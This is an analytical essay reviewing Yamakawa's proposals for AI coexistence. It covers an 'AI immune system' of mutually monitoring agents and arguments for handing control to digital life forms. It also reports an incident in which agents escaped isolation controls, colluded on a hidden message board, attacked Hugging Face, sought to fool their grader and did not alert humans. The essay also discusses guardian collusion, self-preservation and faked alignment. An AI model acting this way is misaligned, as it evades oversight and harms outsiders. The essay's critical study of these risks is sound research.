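Yamakawa's solution is a distributed goal management system, in which agents adjust their local values to each other through dialogue. When two agents clash, a third estimates how much each one's goal contributes to the common goal, and both must accept its ruling. If an agent can't make its own goals consistent with the common goal, another agent recalculates them. Because this takes time, Yamakawa also includes an emergency procedure, in which agents monitor themselves and each other and can suspend a questionable action or temporarily shut an agent down. Designers also have to match jobs, including arbitration, to what each agent can understand.

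For example, suppose agent A melts ice for drinking water and agent B grows algae for oxygen. They share a generator that produces 100 units of power a day, but A requests 70 and B requests 60. One unit provides water for two settlers or oxygen for three, and every settler needs both. Agent C has to divide the power.

| Outcome | Power for A | Power for B | Settlers with water | Settlers with oxygen | Settlers supported |
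|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gets what it wants | 70 | 30 | 140 | 90 | 90 |
| B gets what it wants | 40 | 60 | 80 | 180 | 80 |
| C arbitrates correctly | 60 | 40 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| C overestimates the algae | 80 | 20 | 160 | 60 | 60 |

With a correct ruling, the planet can support more settlers than if either agent had won. In the last row, C wrongly believes that one unit of power produces oxygen for eight settlers. Its ruling is worse than letting either agent take what it wanted, but under the rules both agents must still obey it.

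Yamakawa doesn't explain what would make A and B obey. By his own account, they have come to protect their local values, so each has a reason to resist a ruling that changes those values. He concludes that such a system seems possible to design, although many technical problems remain.

He also thinks AIs would keep the peace more easily than people do. People fear death because it is irreversible, but an agent's software can restart from a stored copy. Factories can build agents of any design, so agents don't need to multiply their own kind. People often guess each other's goals from appearance, but agents can rely on shared design information unless something has failed or been hacked. These differences would remove some causes of war, but A and B would still want more power than the generator produces.

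### The AI immune system

By 2025 Yamakawa was also planning for agents that do not act in good faith. *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* (2025), his public statement on coexistence, includes the idea of using advanced AI as an "immune system" for society. In a talk that July, summarised in *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, he proposed an ecosystem in which AIs monitor and control rogue AIs.

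A group within the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN) is now developing the idea. Its design, described in ALIGN Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *AI Immune System (AIS)*, has AI agents watching each other and reporting anomalies through four layers:

1. Edge sensors monitor what agents do and what resources they use.
2. Local guardians combine these signals and can immediately isolate a program or limit its resources.
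3. Regional hubs deal with larger threats. Thousands of computers would reach a joint decision within one to three seconds, even if attackers had compromised some of them.
4. A global network combines information about threats and updates the policies of the whole system.

The entire response should take 15 to 30 seconds. It could start when an agent departs from its normal behaviour, when its code has an unexpected history, or when it breaks an international agreement that programmers have written into the software. The system would escalate from dialogue to restriction, isolation and finally human judgement. It would also cover people who use AI to cause a catastrophe.

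Under the group's roadmap, the system detects threats and makes recommendations in 2026 and 2027, but people make the decisions. It then begins to handle known threats automatically and becomes almost fully autonomous between 2032 and 2035. The first test is a contest in which participants search conversations between AI agents for signs of collusion over insurance assessments. The agents discuss cheating openly at first and later use code words. Participants also have to recognise harmless cooperation. The contest does not test whether a guardian would resist an agent that tried to recruit it.

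The published design has a target for speed but none for false alarms. Suppose the system checks a million actions a day and ten are harmful. If it catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless actions, it will raise about 1,009 alarms, of which fewer than 1% are real. A person could hardly review each alarm within 30 seconds, and wrongly isolating an agent that helps run a hospital could itself be dangerous.

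The group wants the regional hubs spread across geographically and politically diverse places, but it doesn't specify who would run them or how the owner of a wrongly isolated agent could appeal. Control of the global layer is especially important because anyone who took over its policy updates could change what the rest of the system treats as a threat.

### Mutual checks and human oversight

ALIGN Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *Why We Need an AI Immune System Now* gives two reasons for handing this job to AIs. The first is that people are too slow. Errors can spread across 50 or more systems in tens of seconds, but people may not notice for ten minutes or be able to act for thirty. The group cites Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that launched in January 2026. Tens of thousands of agents joined within a week, and its operators couldn't keep up with the attacks and manipulation.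 The head of bitgrit, one of the project's partners, warned of an "Agent Chain Reaction" for similar reasons, according to *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*.

The other reason is that human standards no longer work. AI systems reach top scores on new tests within a year, may have memorised the questions, and can recognise when someone is testing them. The group therefore wants standards of behaviour to emerge from interactions between different intelligences.

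Under human oversight, software may do most of the monitoring, but people set the standard and can overrule the software. If mutual checks were fully developed, AIs would monitor each other and act on standards that people had not set. The argument about speed supports automatic monitoring in either case. For example, a company could let software freeze a suspicious agent within seconds and have people decide later whether to release it.

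The group's case for giving AIs the final authority depends on its argument about standards, which is weaker. When a test is gamed, people are measuring behaviour badly, but they may still have chosen the right standard. If drivers slow down only near speed cameras, the police need better enforcement, but the speed limit may be sensible.

The group also relies on the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that sufficiently complex AI is in principle impossible to explain, predict or control. It accepts his conclusion for human monitors but expects AI monitors to do much better. Yampolskiy, however, argues that AI monitors can't be accurate either, mainly because nobody can predict new abilities in advance. The group would address this by combining prediction with rapid detection after harmful behaviour begins. This could contain damage that spreads over several minutes, but it would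 be too late if a single action did irreversible harm.

### Guardians with the same faults

The immune system does not avoid the alignment problem, because an arbiter or guardian needs the right goals as well as enough ability. The group relies mainly on the number of monitors, and claims that deceiving all of them becomes exponentially harder as the network grows.

This depends on the monitors making independent mistakes. Suppose ten monitors each miss 30% of deceptions. If their mistakes are independent, all ten will miss the same deception only about six times in a million. But if one deception in ten exploits a fault they all share, at least 10% of deceptions will succeed, even with a thousand monitors.

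Yamakawa recognised part of this problem in 2019, when he wrote that counting the programs that agree with an opinion is pointless because a program can be copied indefinitely. The regional hubs nevertheless depend on agreement among thousands of computers. This agreement protects a decision if attackers capture a few of the computers, but adds little protection if all of them run the same faulty model.

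Monitors from different developers would be less likely to share a fault but more likely to misunderstand each other, which is Yamakawa's comprehension problem. Designers would have to accept some extra confusion and calculation to get more independent judgement. The group acknowledges the need for diversity, but its published overview doesn't say how much is enough.

Guardians could also cooperate against the people they are supposed to protect. The group argues that AIs with different goals would all want social stability and their own survival, and that this shared interest would make their standards durable. But the same interest would give them a reason to protect each other from anyone who might switch them off, so their standards could be durable and still be bad for people.

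### Whether people share a common value

In the thought experiment, agent C can compare every choice by counting settlers, but human disputes rarely have one agreed measure. Suppose one country wants to build a dam that would supply electricity to three million people but leave a million farmers in the next country short of water. Both countries could sincerely support the Sustainable Development Goals on clean energy and clean water and still disagree about how much water the electricity is worth.

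An AI could find a better site or suggest compensation, which might settle some disputes. If it doesn't, someone has to decide how the AI should weigh the two goals. Inoue (2026), in a paper for a machine ethics workshop, points to "deep moral and political disagreement", and an arbiter that imposed one weighting would be taking a side. The arbiter would also need a way to make the losing country comply. An AI powerful enough to force states to obey could also threaten them, so the unanswered question about intervention also involves the risk of domination.

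Yamakawa noted in 2019 that human operators might arbitrarily influence the rulings while they helped run the system. The later plan to let standards emerge reduces this risk, but it departs from his original requirement that people agree on the value first. The group proposes to help people contribute their values in the early phases and to prepare them to adapt later. It acknowledges that there is no guarantee people will find the resulting standards acceptable.

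### What happened when agents organised themselves

In July 2026 OpenAI tested many AI agents on hacking tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models were running under reduced safeguards when they got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks, and most of the attackers wanted to learn how to fool the program they thought would grade them.

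These agents achieved some of what Yamakawa wanted from a society of AIs. They shared goals, divided the work and developed ways to pause or veto each other's actions. Some risked failing their own tasks to help the group. Their coordination sometimes broke down, but it still let them do things that a lone agent probably could not have done. A society of AIs can therefore cooperate well and still harm outsiders.

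About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal research model, which fits the worry that similar AIs will fail together. But the agents also had similar tasks and incentives, and a researcher told the investigators that their training had included some collaboration. Nobody ran the same test with a more varied group, so it's unclear how much their similarity contributed.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person to this kind of behaviour, and none did. Some agents reasoned that reporting wasn't their job or that they had no easy way to do it. Others raised concerns on the message board, as if the group were the proper authority.

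One agent refused to take part in the attack. Another asked the group whether to email the owner of some private data, and seems to have obeyed the veto it received. The veto shows that one AI can sometimes restrain another, but such restraint was rare and did not stop the attack.

The investigation also provided some evidence about AIs as guardians. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse it. They found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. They did not catch it lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed. Better instructions helped somewhat. The model was reviewing records after the event, and a live guardian might behave differently. But a guardian that accepted its suspect's point of view so readily would be a poor check.

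### The case for building it anyway

Supporters of the immune system can reply that the incident was a failure of human oversight. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. Nobody had told the agents to police each other, and they had no obvious channel for reporting. In a system designed for mutual checks, some agents would be assigned to watch the others, with clear instructions to report and the power to isolate them. If the watching agents came from different developers, they would be less likely to join in. The attack developed over days, so even guardians much slower than the 30-second target might have stopped it.

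OpenAI reports in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that the guardrails it uses in production would have detected the incident as unsafe, which gives this reply some support. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, but if the conclusion is right, automatic monitoring could have helped without giving AIs the final say, because OpenAI's staff can change those guardrails. The evidence therefore supports the early phase of the roadmap, in which AIs detect threats and people decide what to do, much better than it supports the plan for near-full autonomy by 2035.

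## Planning for human survival if control is lost

An AI immune system could fail, or its guardians could turn against the people they protect. Yamakawa had been planning for a world outside human control since at least 2023, and his first proposal was that people should hand over control willingly.

### The life revolution argument

Yamakawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Life revolution scenario*, call humanity the Earth's current "technological ruler", meaning the form of life whose technology gives it the most influence over the others. They propose that a society of digital life forms, AI-based entities that can maintain and reproduce themselves, should take over this position. Their argument runs as follows:

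1. All life shares one ultimate goal, the survival of information.
2. Intelligent life develops ever stronger technology, until a conflict among its most powerful members could destroy the whole biosphere.
3. Life that multiplies by copying itself cannot reliably avoid such conflicts, and humans will not stay intelligent enough to govern the technology.
4. A society of digital life forms could solve both problems.
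5. Humanity should therefore help to create that society and let it take over.

The first premise comes from a view of life as a structure that lasts by repairing and copying itself while most things fall into disorder. Yamakawa and Matsuo admit that this does not prove that life has a goal. They adopt the survival of information as the goal because they know of no promising alternative and want one that very different kinds of life could share. They conclude that this goal can be achieved without human beings or even organic bodies, as long as information about people and other life on Earth is part of what survives.

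Even if evolution has worked as though it were preserving information, people are not obliged to adopt that aim. Parents who want their child to live would not accept a perfect record of the child instead. A world without people could preserve information, just as it could fulfill Yamakawa's 2017 wish to preserve "surviving intelligence", so the premise already contains much of the argument's conclusion.

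The second premise is easier to accept. Yamakawa had already compared such a world to a small room full of bombs, and he and Matsuo give nuclear winter and engineered viruses as examples.

For the third and fourth premises, they use a diagram from the study of accidents and failures to break the danger of mutual destruction down into 17 problems, each paired with a solution. Seven of the problems are concrete, and the rest follow from them.

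| Problem for biological life | Proposed digital solution |
|---|---|
| Bodies and brains reproduce only by copying themselves | Factories can build any design |
| Evolution tests only designs close to the parents | Simulations can test very different designs |
| Only members of one species share design data | The whole society shares its designs |
| Unreliable communication makes individuals suspicious | Digital links carry information reliably |
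| Brains have limited computing power | Computers are fast and can be very large |
| Individuals try to stay alive all the time | Individuals can shut down and restart later |
| Genetic information lasts only in living copies | Digital storage is cheap |

With the first three solutions, the society could keep designing more intelligent members. Better communication and more computing power would let those members adjust their goals to one another's, using the goal management system from Yamakawa's 2019 paper on peace among AIs. Most individuals would stay dormant until the society needed them, which would save resources. Yamakawa and Matsuo call this restraint "knowing contentment".

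### Problems that digital life could share

On this account, biological life gets into trouble because it multiplies without limit and thrifty groups lose to greedy ones. But software is much easier to copy than an animal. Suppose a society has 1,000 digital agents and one starts doubling every day while the other 999 keep to the rules. After ten days it has become 1,024 copies and outnumbers the rest. A shortage of hardware would slow it down, and other agents might notice and stop it, but the society would then depend on policing, as human societies do, and being digital would not have removed the problem.

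Yamakawa and Matsuo also use instrumental convergence in two ways that are hard to reconcile. They expect advanced AIs to drift away from any friendly goals humans give them and to put more weight on their own survival, yet also to keep pursuing a common goal. They could reply that the common goal is survival, so the drift would lead towards it. However, agents that each seek their own survival may fight over the same power station, and they may refuse to shut down unless they trust the others to restart them.

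Yamakawa and Matsuo also compare the two societies unevenly, judging human society by its history of war and waste and the digital society by what a good design would allow. A fair comparison would include digital societies with bad designs, or human societies with better institutions and AI tools. They do identify real advantages of digital life, such as the ability to pause without dying, but these show only that a stable digital society might be possible, not that it would be more stable than ours.

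### From losing control to giving it up

Yamakawa and Matsuo want people to treat digital life forms as successors and raise them "with parental love". They point out that people have gradually extended their concern from the family to the nation and then to humanity, and could extend it further. They also cite a line from the *Shiji*, an ancient Chinese history, about leaving once one's work is done.

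Yamakawa and Matsuo want to keep the change from being a disaster for people, so they sketch a soft landing. At first humans and AIs would need each other, because humans would still have some mental and physical abilities that machines lacked. Later only humans would benefit from the relationship. Since digital life would think far faster than people, humans would need representatives that could keep up. Yamakawa and Matsuo call these representatives "digital sapiences", digital beings with human-like patterns of thought drawn from human culture, brains, bodies and genes. Some might be uploaded versions of particular people.

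Yamakawa and Matsuo describe the stages with scenarios from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. Humans, uploads and AIs would first coexist under a system of property rights. An AI would then protect people while hiding so well that many would doubt it existed. In the last stage, digital descendants would replace humanity. Respondents to a Future of Life Institute survey cited in the paper ranked these scenarios second, third and fifth by preference. Their favourite was a future in which people have no incentive to create superintelligence, which Yamakawa and Matsuo consider unrealistic because of the race to develop AI.

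The prediction that humans will lose control does not by itself justify handing over leadership. A voluntary handover would cause the loss if people could otherwise have kept control, and if AIs were going to take over anyway, its only possible benefit would be better terms for humans. The argument therefore depends on evidence that AIs would treat people better after a voluntary handover than after a forced one. Yamakawa and Matsuo offer little such evidence, and they concede that there is "no guarantee" that a digital society would keep its initial values.

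Their second reason for the handover is that humans might destroy the biosphere even if AI stayed under control. Yampolskiy partly supports them in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). He argues that human control is not safe because people can give contradictory or malevolent orders. But he also thinks that if AI were in control, people would be subject to its whims, although this need not mean extinction. On his account, neither arrangement provides both control and safety, so the dangers of human rule are not enough to justify AI rule.

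Another reason for caution is that handing over control may be irreversible. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that regards losing control of an unaligned superintelligence as permanent. If that is right, people who keep control can still hand it over later, but they cannot take it back once they have. Yamakawa and Matsuo can reply that a nuclear war would be irreversible too. Waiting is the better choice unless the risk of such a disaster during the delay exceeds the risk of handing over to the wrong successor, and they do not estimate either risk.

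Their own conclusion is more hesitant than the title of their paper. They say a life revolution may not be best for humanity, but could be the "next best option" if people cannot stop wasting resources or fighting, or if AI is about to oust them. They list five limitations:

- Nobody has identified the technology that would make a digital society self-sufficient.
- They have worked out only one example of a path to a stable society.
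- They cannot dispel people's discomfort at a final stage in which only human-like digital patterns remain.
- Digital sapiences may not be ready when digital life forms are.
- Nobody has found a way to keep digital sapiences useful to that society, although their survival would depend on it.

The third limitation is more than a public relations problem. If people object because they expect humanity to die out, the final stage confirms that expectation.

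### How the argument changed in 2024

Yamakawa explains in a background note to the later version, *Sustainability of Digital Life Form Societies* (2024), that he and Matsuo withdrew the original paper from a journal. He then restructured its first half for a conference and emphasised what the findings could contribute to human survival. He kept the diagram and most of the reasoning, but cut the sections on voluntary retirement and the three stages and no longer described the survival of information as the universal goal of life.

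Yamakawa now concludes that a well-designed digital society could become a stable foundation for human society. He argues that such a society would be too large and complex for people to manage, so it could support them only if it could sustain itself.

This makes the aim much easier to accept, but nothing replaces the old conclusion. A digital society must be stable before it can support people, but it must also want to support them. Yamakawa's diagram deals with conflict and waste among the digital life forms, and none of its 17 problems concerns their treatment of humans.

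### How long AI would need people

Humans might keep some bargaining power for as long as AIs depend on them for chips, electricity and repairs. To help estimate how long that could be, *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists the technologies an AI would need to maintain and develop its own hardware, which Yamakawa calls self-sustaining technologies. He asked ChatGPT for a list and combined its answers with his own knowledge, arriving at 21 technologies in five groups that cover hardware, resources, sensing, learning and cooperation.

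He then asked language models to rate the difficulty of each technology on a scale from 1 to 5, in steps of half a point. Level 1 meant that a solution would take between a few months and several years. Level 3 meant a few decades, and level 5 meant possibly more than a century. The models gave four ratings for each technology:

- with full human support, including physical help;
- with remote support, such as supplies and control from a distance;
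- without support on Earth;
- without support in space, assuming that humans had already solved the basic problems of building a facility there.

Yamakawa collected five sets of ratings, three from versions of ChatGPT and two from Google's Gemini. The three ChatGPT runs and the first Gemini run broadly agreed.

| Human support | Four similar runs | Second Gemini run |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Several decades | Hardest case |
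| Remote | Just under a century for many technologies | Easier than full support |
| None, on Earth | From several decades to over a century | Easier than remote support |
| None, in space | Over a century | A few decades for most technologies |

Self-replication was among the most difficult technologies, since an AI that reproduced its own hardware would currently need something like a chip factory. Yamakawa concluded that, at the current level of technology, an AI would probably take more than 100 years to become fully independent without human help, and that human help could shorten this considerably.

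These ratings are very weak evidence about dates. Yamakawa matched difficulty levels to years after seeing the first run's results, then gave that scale to the models in the later runs. "Over a century" is therefore just the scale's label for a rating of 5, and no model had to work through how long it would take to build an autonomous chip factory. The four similar runs are also not independent, because the models probably learned from much of the same text and Yamakawa gave them the same list.

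The second Gemini run is the most informative because it reversed the order of the four cases for all 21 technologies, which shows how easily the answers change. If Gemini had rated each technology separately, some would probably have kept their old order. It seems more likely that it interpreted the scale or the question differently. The ChatGPT prompt, as printed in English, also describes the two cases without support in identical words, although this may be a translation error from the Japanese.

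Yamakawa instead explored reasons why space might be easier, such as plenty of sunlight, fewer regulations and no people competing for resources. He also suggested that temperatures near the Earth vary little, but the surfaces of a satellite in low orbit heat and cool about sixteen times a day as it passes in and out of sunlight. With some effort a person can find reasons for either ordering, so reasons found afterwards do not show that the second run was right.

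He warns readers not to trust the ratings too much. He defends them by arguing that human forecasts often lack clear logic too, and that a language model can quickly summarise common knowledge as a starting point. This argument is fair for the list of technologies, which engineers could now correct. A researcher could make the ratings more useful by repeating them many times with the cases in random order and by including technologies whose development times are already known.

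Independence could come sooner than estimated. Yamakawa notes that the ratings do not properly account for AIs speeding up research on learning software, which needs few physical experiments. In addition, three of the 21 technologies concern ethics, and the models gave the top difficulty rating to following human ethics without any humans present. An AI might not need that ability to survive, so including it could make the estimate too long.

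People would also not necessarily be safe during a century in which AI depended on them, because an AI that could not build chips could still pay, persuade or threaten the people who could. Yamakawa warns that AIs might force people into labour, though he also thinks people might willingly work for AIs that improved their lives. He suggests that humanity could keep its bargaining power by delaying AI's physical independence, but an AI that wanted to survive might see the delay as hostile.

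### Post-singularity symbiosis

Yamakawa had published his broader programme on the forum LessWrong that June, a month before the recast paper on digital societies appeared there. *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* (Yamakawa, 2024) named the field post-singularity symbiosis (PSS), which would study how humans could survive and live well, keeping their current values as far as possible, in a world where a lasting superintelligence has the dominant influence.

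He starts from the premise that humans cannot control superintelligence as they wish, and divides it into three parts. First, superintelligence beyond human control is likely to arrive, and stopping its development is difficult. Second, any superintelligence that survives will want to preserve its software and the hardware it runs on. Third, given both, people should look for ways to adapt while preserving as many of their values as possible.

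The first of the field's three branches is the analysis of superintelligence. Researchers would simulate groups of AIs to see what values develop, look for what could make a society of AIs unstable, and ask what humans might be worth to it. They would also try to estimate when that society would stop needing people.

In the second branch, researchers would try to guide superintelligence. Yamakawa hopes to encourage what he calls universal altruism (concern for all intelligent life) and to manage the period before a superintelligence becomes stable. An AI modelled closely on the human brain might act as an interpreter. He also raises much harsher options, such as switches that would disable electronics worldwide with electromagnetic pulses, or pretending to have kill switches. He warns that such methods could destroy trust between humans and the superintelligence.

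The third branch, human enhancement, is mostly about society. Researchers would redesign economies for a world with little human work, build decentralised institutions, preserve cultures and consider settlements in space. Yamakawa drafted ten principles for survival, several of which apply "under the control of AI".

PSS differs from alignment in that its researchers ask what people could still do if alignment failed. Yamakawa includes machine ethics and value alignment in the field but considers them insufficient for full control. He also admits that PSS might prove unnecessary if superintelligence takes more than a century, humanity halts its development, or someone finds a revolutionary method of control.

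Yamakawa calls PSS humanity's "last bastion" of survival, so he sees a point in preparing rather than giving up. PSS also differs from welcoming human replacement, because its definition requires humans to survive. However, he has not fully separated it from his earlier view. In the study of self-sustaining technologies, he still mentions treating AIs as humanity's successors as a possible reason to help them become independent.

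### From the workshop to machine ethics

*Toward the Post-Singularity Symbiosis Research* (Yamakawa, Hayashi and Okamoto, 2024) extended the aim to the well-being of AIs and good relations between AIs and humans. Okamoto also considers AI rights an important part of the field. Caring about an AI's welfare might be right for its own sake, but it would help people survive only if the AI cared about their welfare in return.

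The first PSS workshop took place in Philadelphia in March 2025, at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Yamakawa's call for papers, *[CFP] PSS 2025*, listed Yampolskiy as keynote speaker. The AAAI magazine listed the workshop alongside others on music, urban planning and education. Inclusion in the conference gave the idea an international audience but did not mean that AAAI accepted its premise.

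Yamakawa was not fully satisfied with the outcome. In an August 2025 panel reported by SIG-AGI (2025), a Japanese research group on AGI, he said many presentations at the conference had focused on risks, and it was time to think about solutions. He praised Taichiro Endo, a workshop presenter who uses theories of adult moral development to assess language models and tries to move them to a higher stage by having them reflect on dilemmas. Endo said the models had progressed but had not reached his target. Even if they did, their answers about dilemmas might not predict what they would do with real power.

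Another panellist, Naoto Iwahashi, doubted the need for such urgency because he thought AI was unlikely to seriously threaten humanity for at least the next few decades. He wanted researchers to work on tools that help people, such as systems that prevent accidents by elderly drivers. He also wanted humans to design AI's motives carefully and include a motive to prevent catastrophes. Yamakawa replied that current technical barriers left time to prepare. Their positions are compatible in the near term, since Iwahashi's safety tools would be useful whether or not Yamakawa is right about superintelligence.

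By December 2025 the emphasis had moved from surviving a dominant AI to forming shared norms with it. *Emergent Machine Ethics* (Yamakawa and Endo, 2025) contrasts a "Control Paradigm" with a "Symbiosis Paradigm" that aims for an egalitarian relationship with AI. In January 2026 the AI Alignment Network set up its Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, partly to continue the work on PSS.

The name PSS is particular to Japan, but researchers elsewhere have taken up similar questions. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Duvenaud and his colleagues held a workshop in July 2025 on what a civilisation with AGI might settle into.

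### Influencing an AI that nobody controls

When Yamakawa published *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto*, one reader objected that equal coexistence with a superintelligence would require solving alignment or control first, because otherwise the AI would eventually do something catastrophic. Another reader replied that coexistence need not be equal, and interpreted Yamakawa as still wanting more work on alignment while also looking for ways to preserve some human flourishing if control fails.

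The reply answers the charge that PSS ignores alignment, but only part of the objection about influence. Researchers who give an AI lasting altruistic values before it becomes powerful have largely solved the alignment problem, and if the values don't last, the guidance has failed. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) illustrates how values might fade with a fern that persuades a first-grader to look after it. The first-grader writes instructions for a second-grader, and so on up to the head of General Motors. Each step may seem to work, but the company is unlikely to end up doing what the fern wants. The example is aimed at AI companies that plan to have each AI align the next, and it applies equally to a digital society that keeps redesigning itself.

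Some kinds of influence do not require shared values. People trade with companies that care nothing about them, and countries deter enemies they cannot govern. Humans could influence an AI in these ways while it needed their work or could be deterred by their weapons, but this influence would weaken as the AI became more capable. Bluffing about a kill switch is an especially poor plan against a far more intelligent AI, particularly since people have already discussed the idea on a public forum.

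Yamakawa has suggested other reasons for a superintelligence to keep people alive. On the 2025 panel, he said a sufficiently intelligent AI would see the value of diversity in an unpredictable world, though he was unsure how far this would go. According to *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, he also thinks AIs could learn from the robustness and redundancy that biological societies have developed over long periods. But his 2023 paper contains a strong argument against relying on these reasons. If keeping information in large numbers of living bodies is wasteful and digital storage takes few resources, an AI that valued human diversity could keep an archive and let the people die.

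The branch on human enhancement avoids much of this difficulty. A region with its own food supply, local electricity and people who can run a hospital without AI is better prepared for many failures, whatever the AI's goals are. These measures would be most useful if people lost control gradually, or in some places before others. They would offer little protection against a superintelligence that aimed to remove everyone.

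### Prudence or surrender

In the call for papers, Yamakawa argued that PSS becomes more crucial as the chance of human survival gets smaller. In his extreme example, the chance rises from 1% to 10%, a tenfold increase. But that is a gain of nine percentage points, slightly less than going from 50% to 60%. The value of PSS depends on how much it can add to the chance of survival, and a low starting chance may also mean that little can be done.

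The larger worry is that planning for failure could weaken efforts to prevent it. If people survive whenever they keep control, then:

chance of survival = chance of keeping control + (chance of losing control × chance of surviving the loss)

If the chance of losing control is 50%, and PSS raises the chance of surviving that loss from 1% to 10%, the overall chance of survival rises from 50.5% to 55%. But if talk of coexistence also makes companies and governments less careful, and the chance of losing control rises to 55%, the gain disappears. If the chance of losing control was already 90%, it would have to reach 99% to cancel the gain. People who still expect prevention to work therefore have more reason to worry about this side effect than people who think losing control is almost inevitable.

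Yamakawa replies that PSS is "prudent preparation", given how fast AI is advancing and how difficult the other measures are. Preparing for a loss of control need not make people careless about preventing one. This argument is reasonable for decentralised institutions or research on how groups of AIs behave, since neither makes a loss of control more likely. It is less convincing for his proposal to help a new superintelligence become more intelligent as quickly as possible by investing early in basic physics. He wants this as a defence against dangers such as hostile extraterrestrials, but it would also give people less time to correct a mistake.

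His first premise could also do harm by becoming self-fulfilling. If enough governments and companies accept that superintelligence is coming anyway, they will have less reason to attempt a halt. Yamakawa treats the difficulty of stopping development as a reason to prepare for superintelligence, while *Keep the Future Human* starts from a similar belief that nobody could control such a system and concludes that people should not build it. Yamakawa admits that humanity might still stop, which leaves room for both preparing and attempting a halt, but a government with limited money and political attention would have to decide how much to give to each.

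## Coexistence by mutual adjustment between humans and AIs

Yamakawa's plans for survival under AI did not specify what kind of relationship people should want with it. Since 2024 he has proposed mutual alignment, in which humans and AIs adjust to each other. He asks people to revise some of their own values as well as the AI's.

### What each side would change

Yamakawa (2024) set out this idea for a university symposium in *超知能と人類の架け橋としてのヒト脳型AI* ("Human brain-like AI as a bridge between superintelligence and humanity"). He wrote that alignment researchers assume superintelligence is a tool for people to control, and that this approach has limits. He would rather recognise superintelligence as a holder of rights and build a good relationship with it on equal terms, with each side respecting the other's sovereignty and dignity.

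Suppose an AI manages a river. Farmers want the water for their rice fields, but the AI cares more about the fish. Under one-way alignment, engineers change the AI until it values the fields as the farmers do. Under obedience, the AI keeps its own view but releases the water because the farmers order it to. In a bargain, both sides keep their aims and trade. The farmers might, for example, supply electricity in return for water. Under mutual alignment, the farmers come to care more about the fish, and the AI more about the farms.

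Bargaining and mutual alignment differ most when the balance of power shifts. If the AI builds its own power station, it no longer needs the farmers' electricity and the bargain ends, but it may go on releasing water if it has come to care about the farms.

*Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) makes a similar proposal. It argues that one-way alignment is insufficient because good feedback from people is expensive, human oversight may fail, and a superintelligence may pretend to be aligned. It proposes giving AI self-reflection and empathy so that it infers people's intentions of its own accord, while human values evolve in response. But an AI that can fake agreement with human values can also fake its half of a mutual adjustment, in which case people would change their values without any real change by the AI.

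Even sincere adjustment can be lopsided. Suppose the two sides start 100 points apart, and in every round of dialogue each moves a fixed fraction of the remaining gap. They eventually meet, and the distance people have moved is:

human movement = 100 × human fraction ÷ (human fraction + AI fraction)

If people and an AI each move 5% of the gap at every step, they meet in the middle, but if people move 9% and the AI moves 1%, people cover 90% of the gap. A superintelligence would probably be more persuasive than people, so they could give up nearly all of their original position in a process that both sides call mutual. Yamakawa did not specify which human values should stay fixed or how people could distinguish learning from manipulation.

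He also argued for equality on moral grounds. He expected advanced AIs to protect themselves and perhaps to "feel" pain or discomfort, meaning that they would respond to their circumstances in a corresponding way. To avoid discrimination, he argued, people should recognise such AIs as a new species with sovereignty and dignity. This is a large step from a rather weak definition of feeling. Many people accept that animals suffer and deserve protection, but few conclude that animals should have sovereignty. An argument for giving it to AIs would need more than a response that resembles pain.

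### A human-like interpreter

A superintelligence might think much faster than people, in ways they could not follow, which would make dialogue difficult. Yamakawa's solution is human brain-morphic AI, which resembles the human brain closely enough to think in a human way. It would run at nearly the speed of a superintelligence and act as a bridge between the two sides. He gave five examples of its possible roles:

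- an explainer, which simulates human thought and behaviour so that other superintelligences can understand them;
- a messenger, which explains to people how those superintelligences think and what their society has decided;
- a preserver, which carries on human culture because it has similar values and a virtual body;
- a successor, which people accept as their offspring and whose survival they support;
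- an advocate, which argues among superintelligences for the survival and welfare of the people still alive.

Yamakawa thinks people could trust this AI because of what he calls brain-based interpretability. Engineers could match its computations to activity in the human nervous system, then use neuroscience to interpret its states, including pain and empathy. If the circuit corresponding to a pain-processing region became active whenever the AI considered a certain proposal, that would be a clue to how it regarded the proposal.

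Brain-based interpretability helps people understand the bridge AI, but not the superintelligence it connects them to, whose computations need not match anything in a brain. The bridge AI would have to understand the superintelligence by other means, and people would depend on its account. The most dangerous mistakes could therefore occur where brain-based interpretability does not help.

The bridge's speed suits it to its job but also makes it hard to check. If it thought 10,000 times as fast as a person, one day of its discussions would be equivalent to about 27 years of human thought, which it might have to summarise in an hour. It could mislead people without saying anything false, by choosing what to leave out.

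Some of the roles could also work against people. A good simulation of human thought would help a superintelligence understand what people need, but also find arguments they cannot resist. Being understood ordinarily carries this risk, which grows as the simulation becomes more accurate.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) warns that even an emulated brain may behave less morally than the original, because its surroundings and abilities are so different. This applies strongly to a bridge, which would constantly negotiate with superintelligences at a speed no person has experienced. The review also notes that nobody knows whether mathematical guarantees for other designs will ever deserve more trust than a brain-like AI. A bridge might therefore be unreliable even if it is the best interpreter available.

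A language model could probably do much of the messenger's work without a brain-like design. The distinctive claim for human brain-morphic AI is that it would share something of human pain, empathy and bodily experience. Researchers could test whether this matters by giving both kinds of AI the same unfamiliar human dilemmas and comparing how well each predicts what people feel and why.

### A new reason for copying the brain

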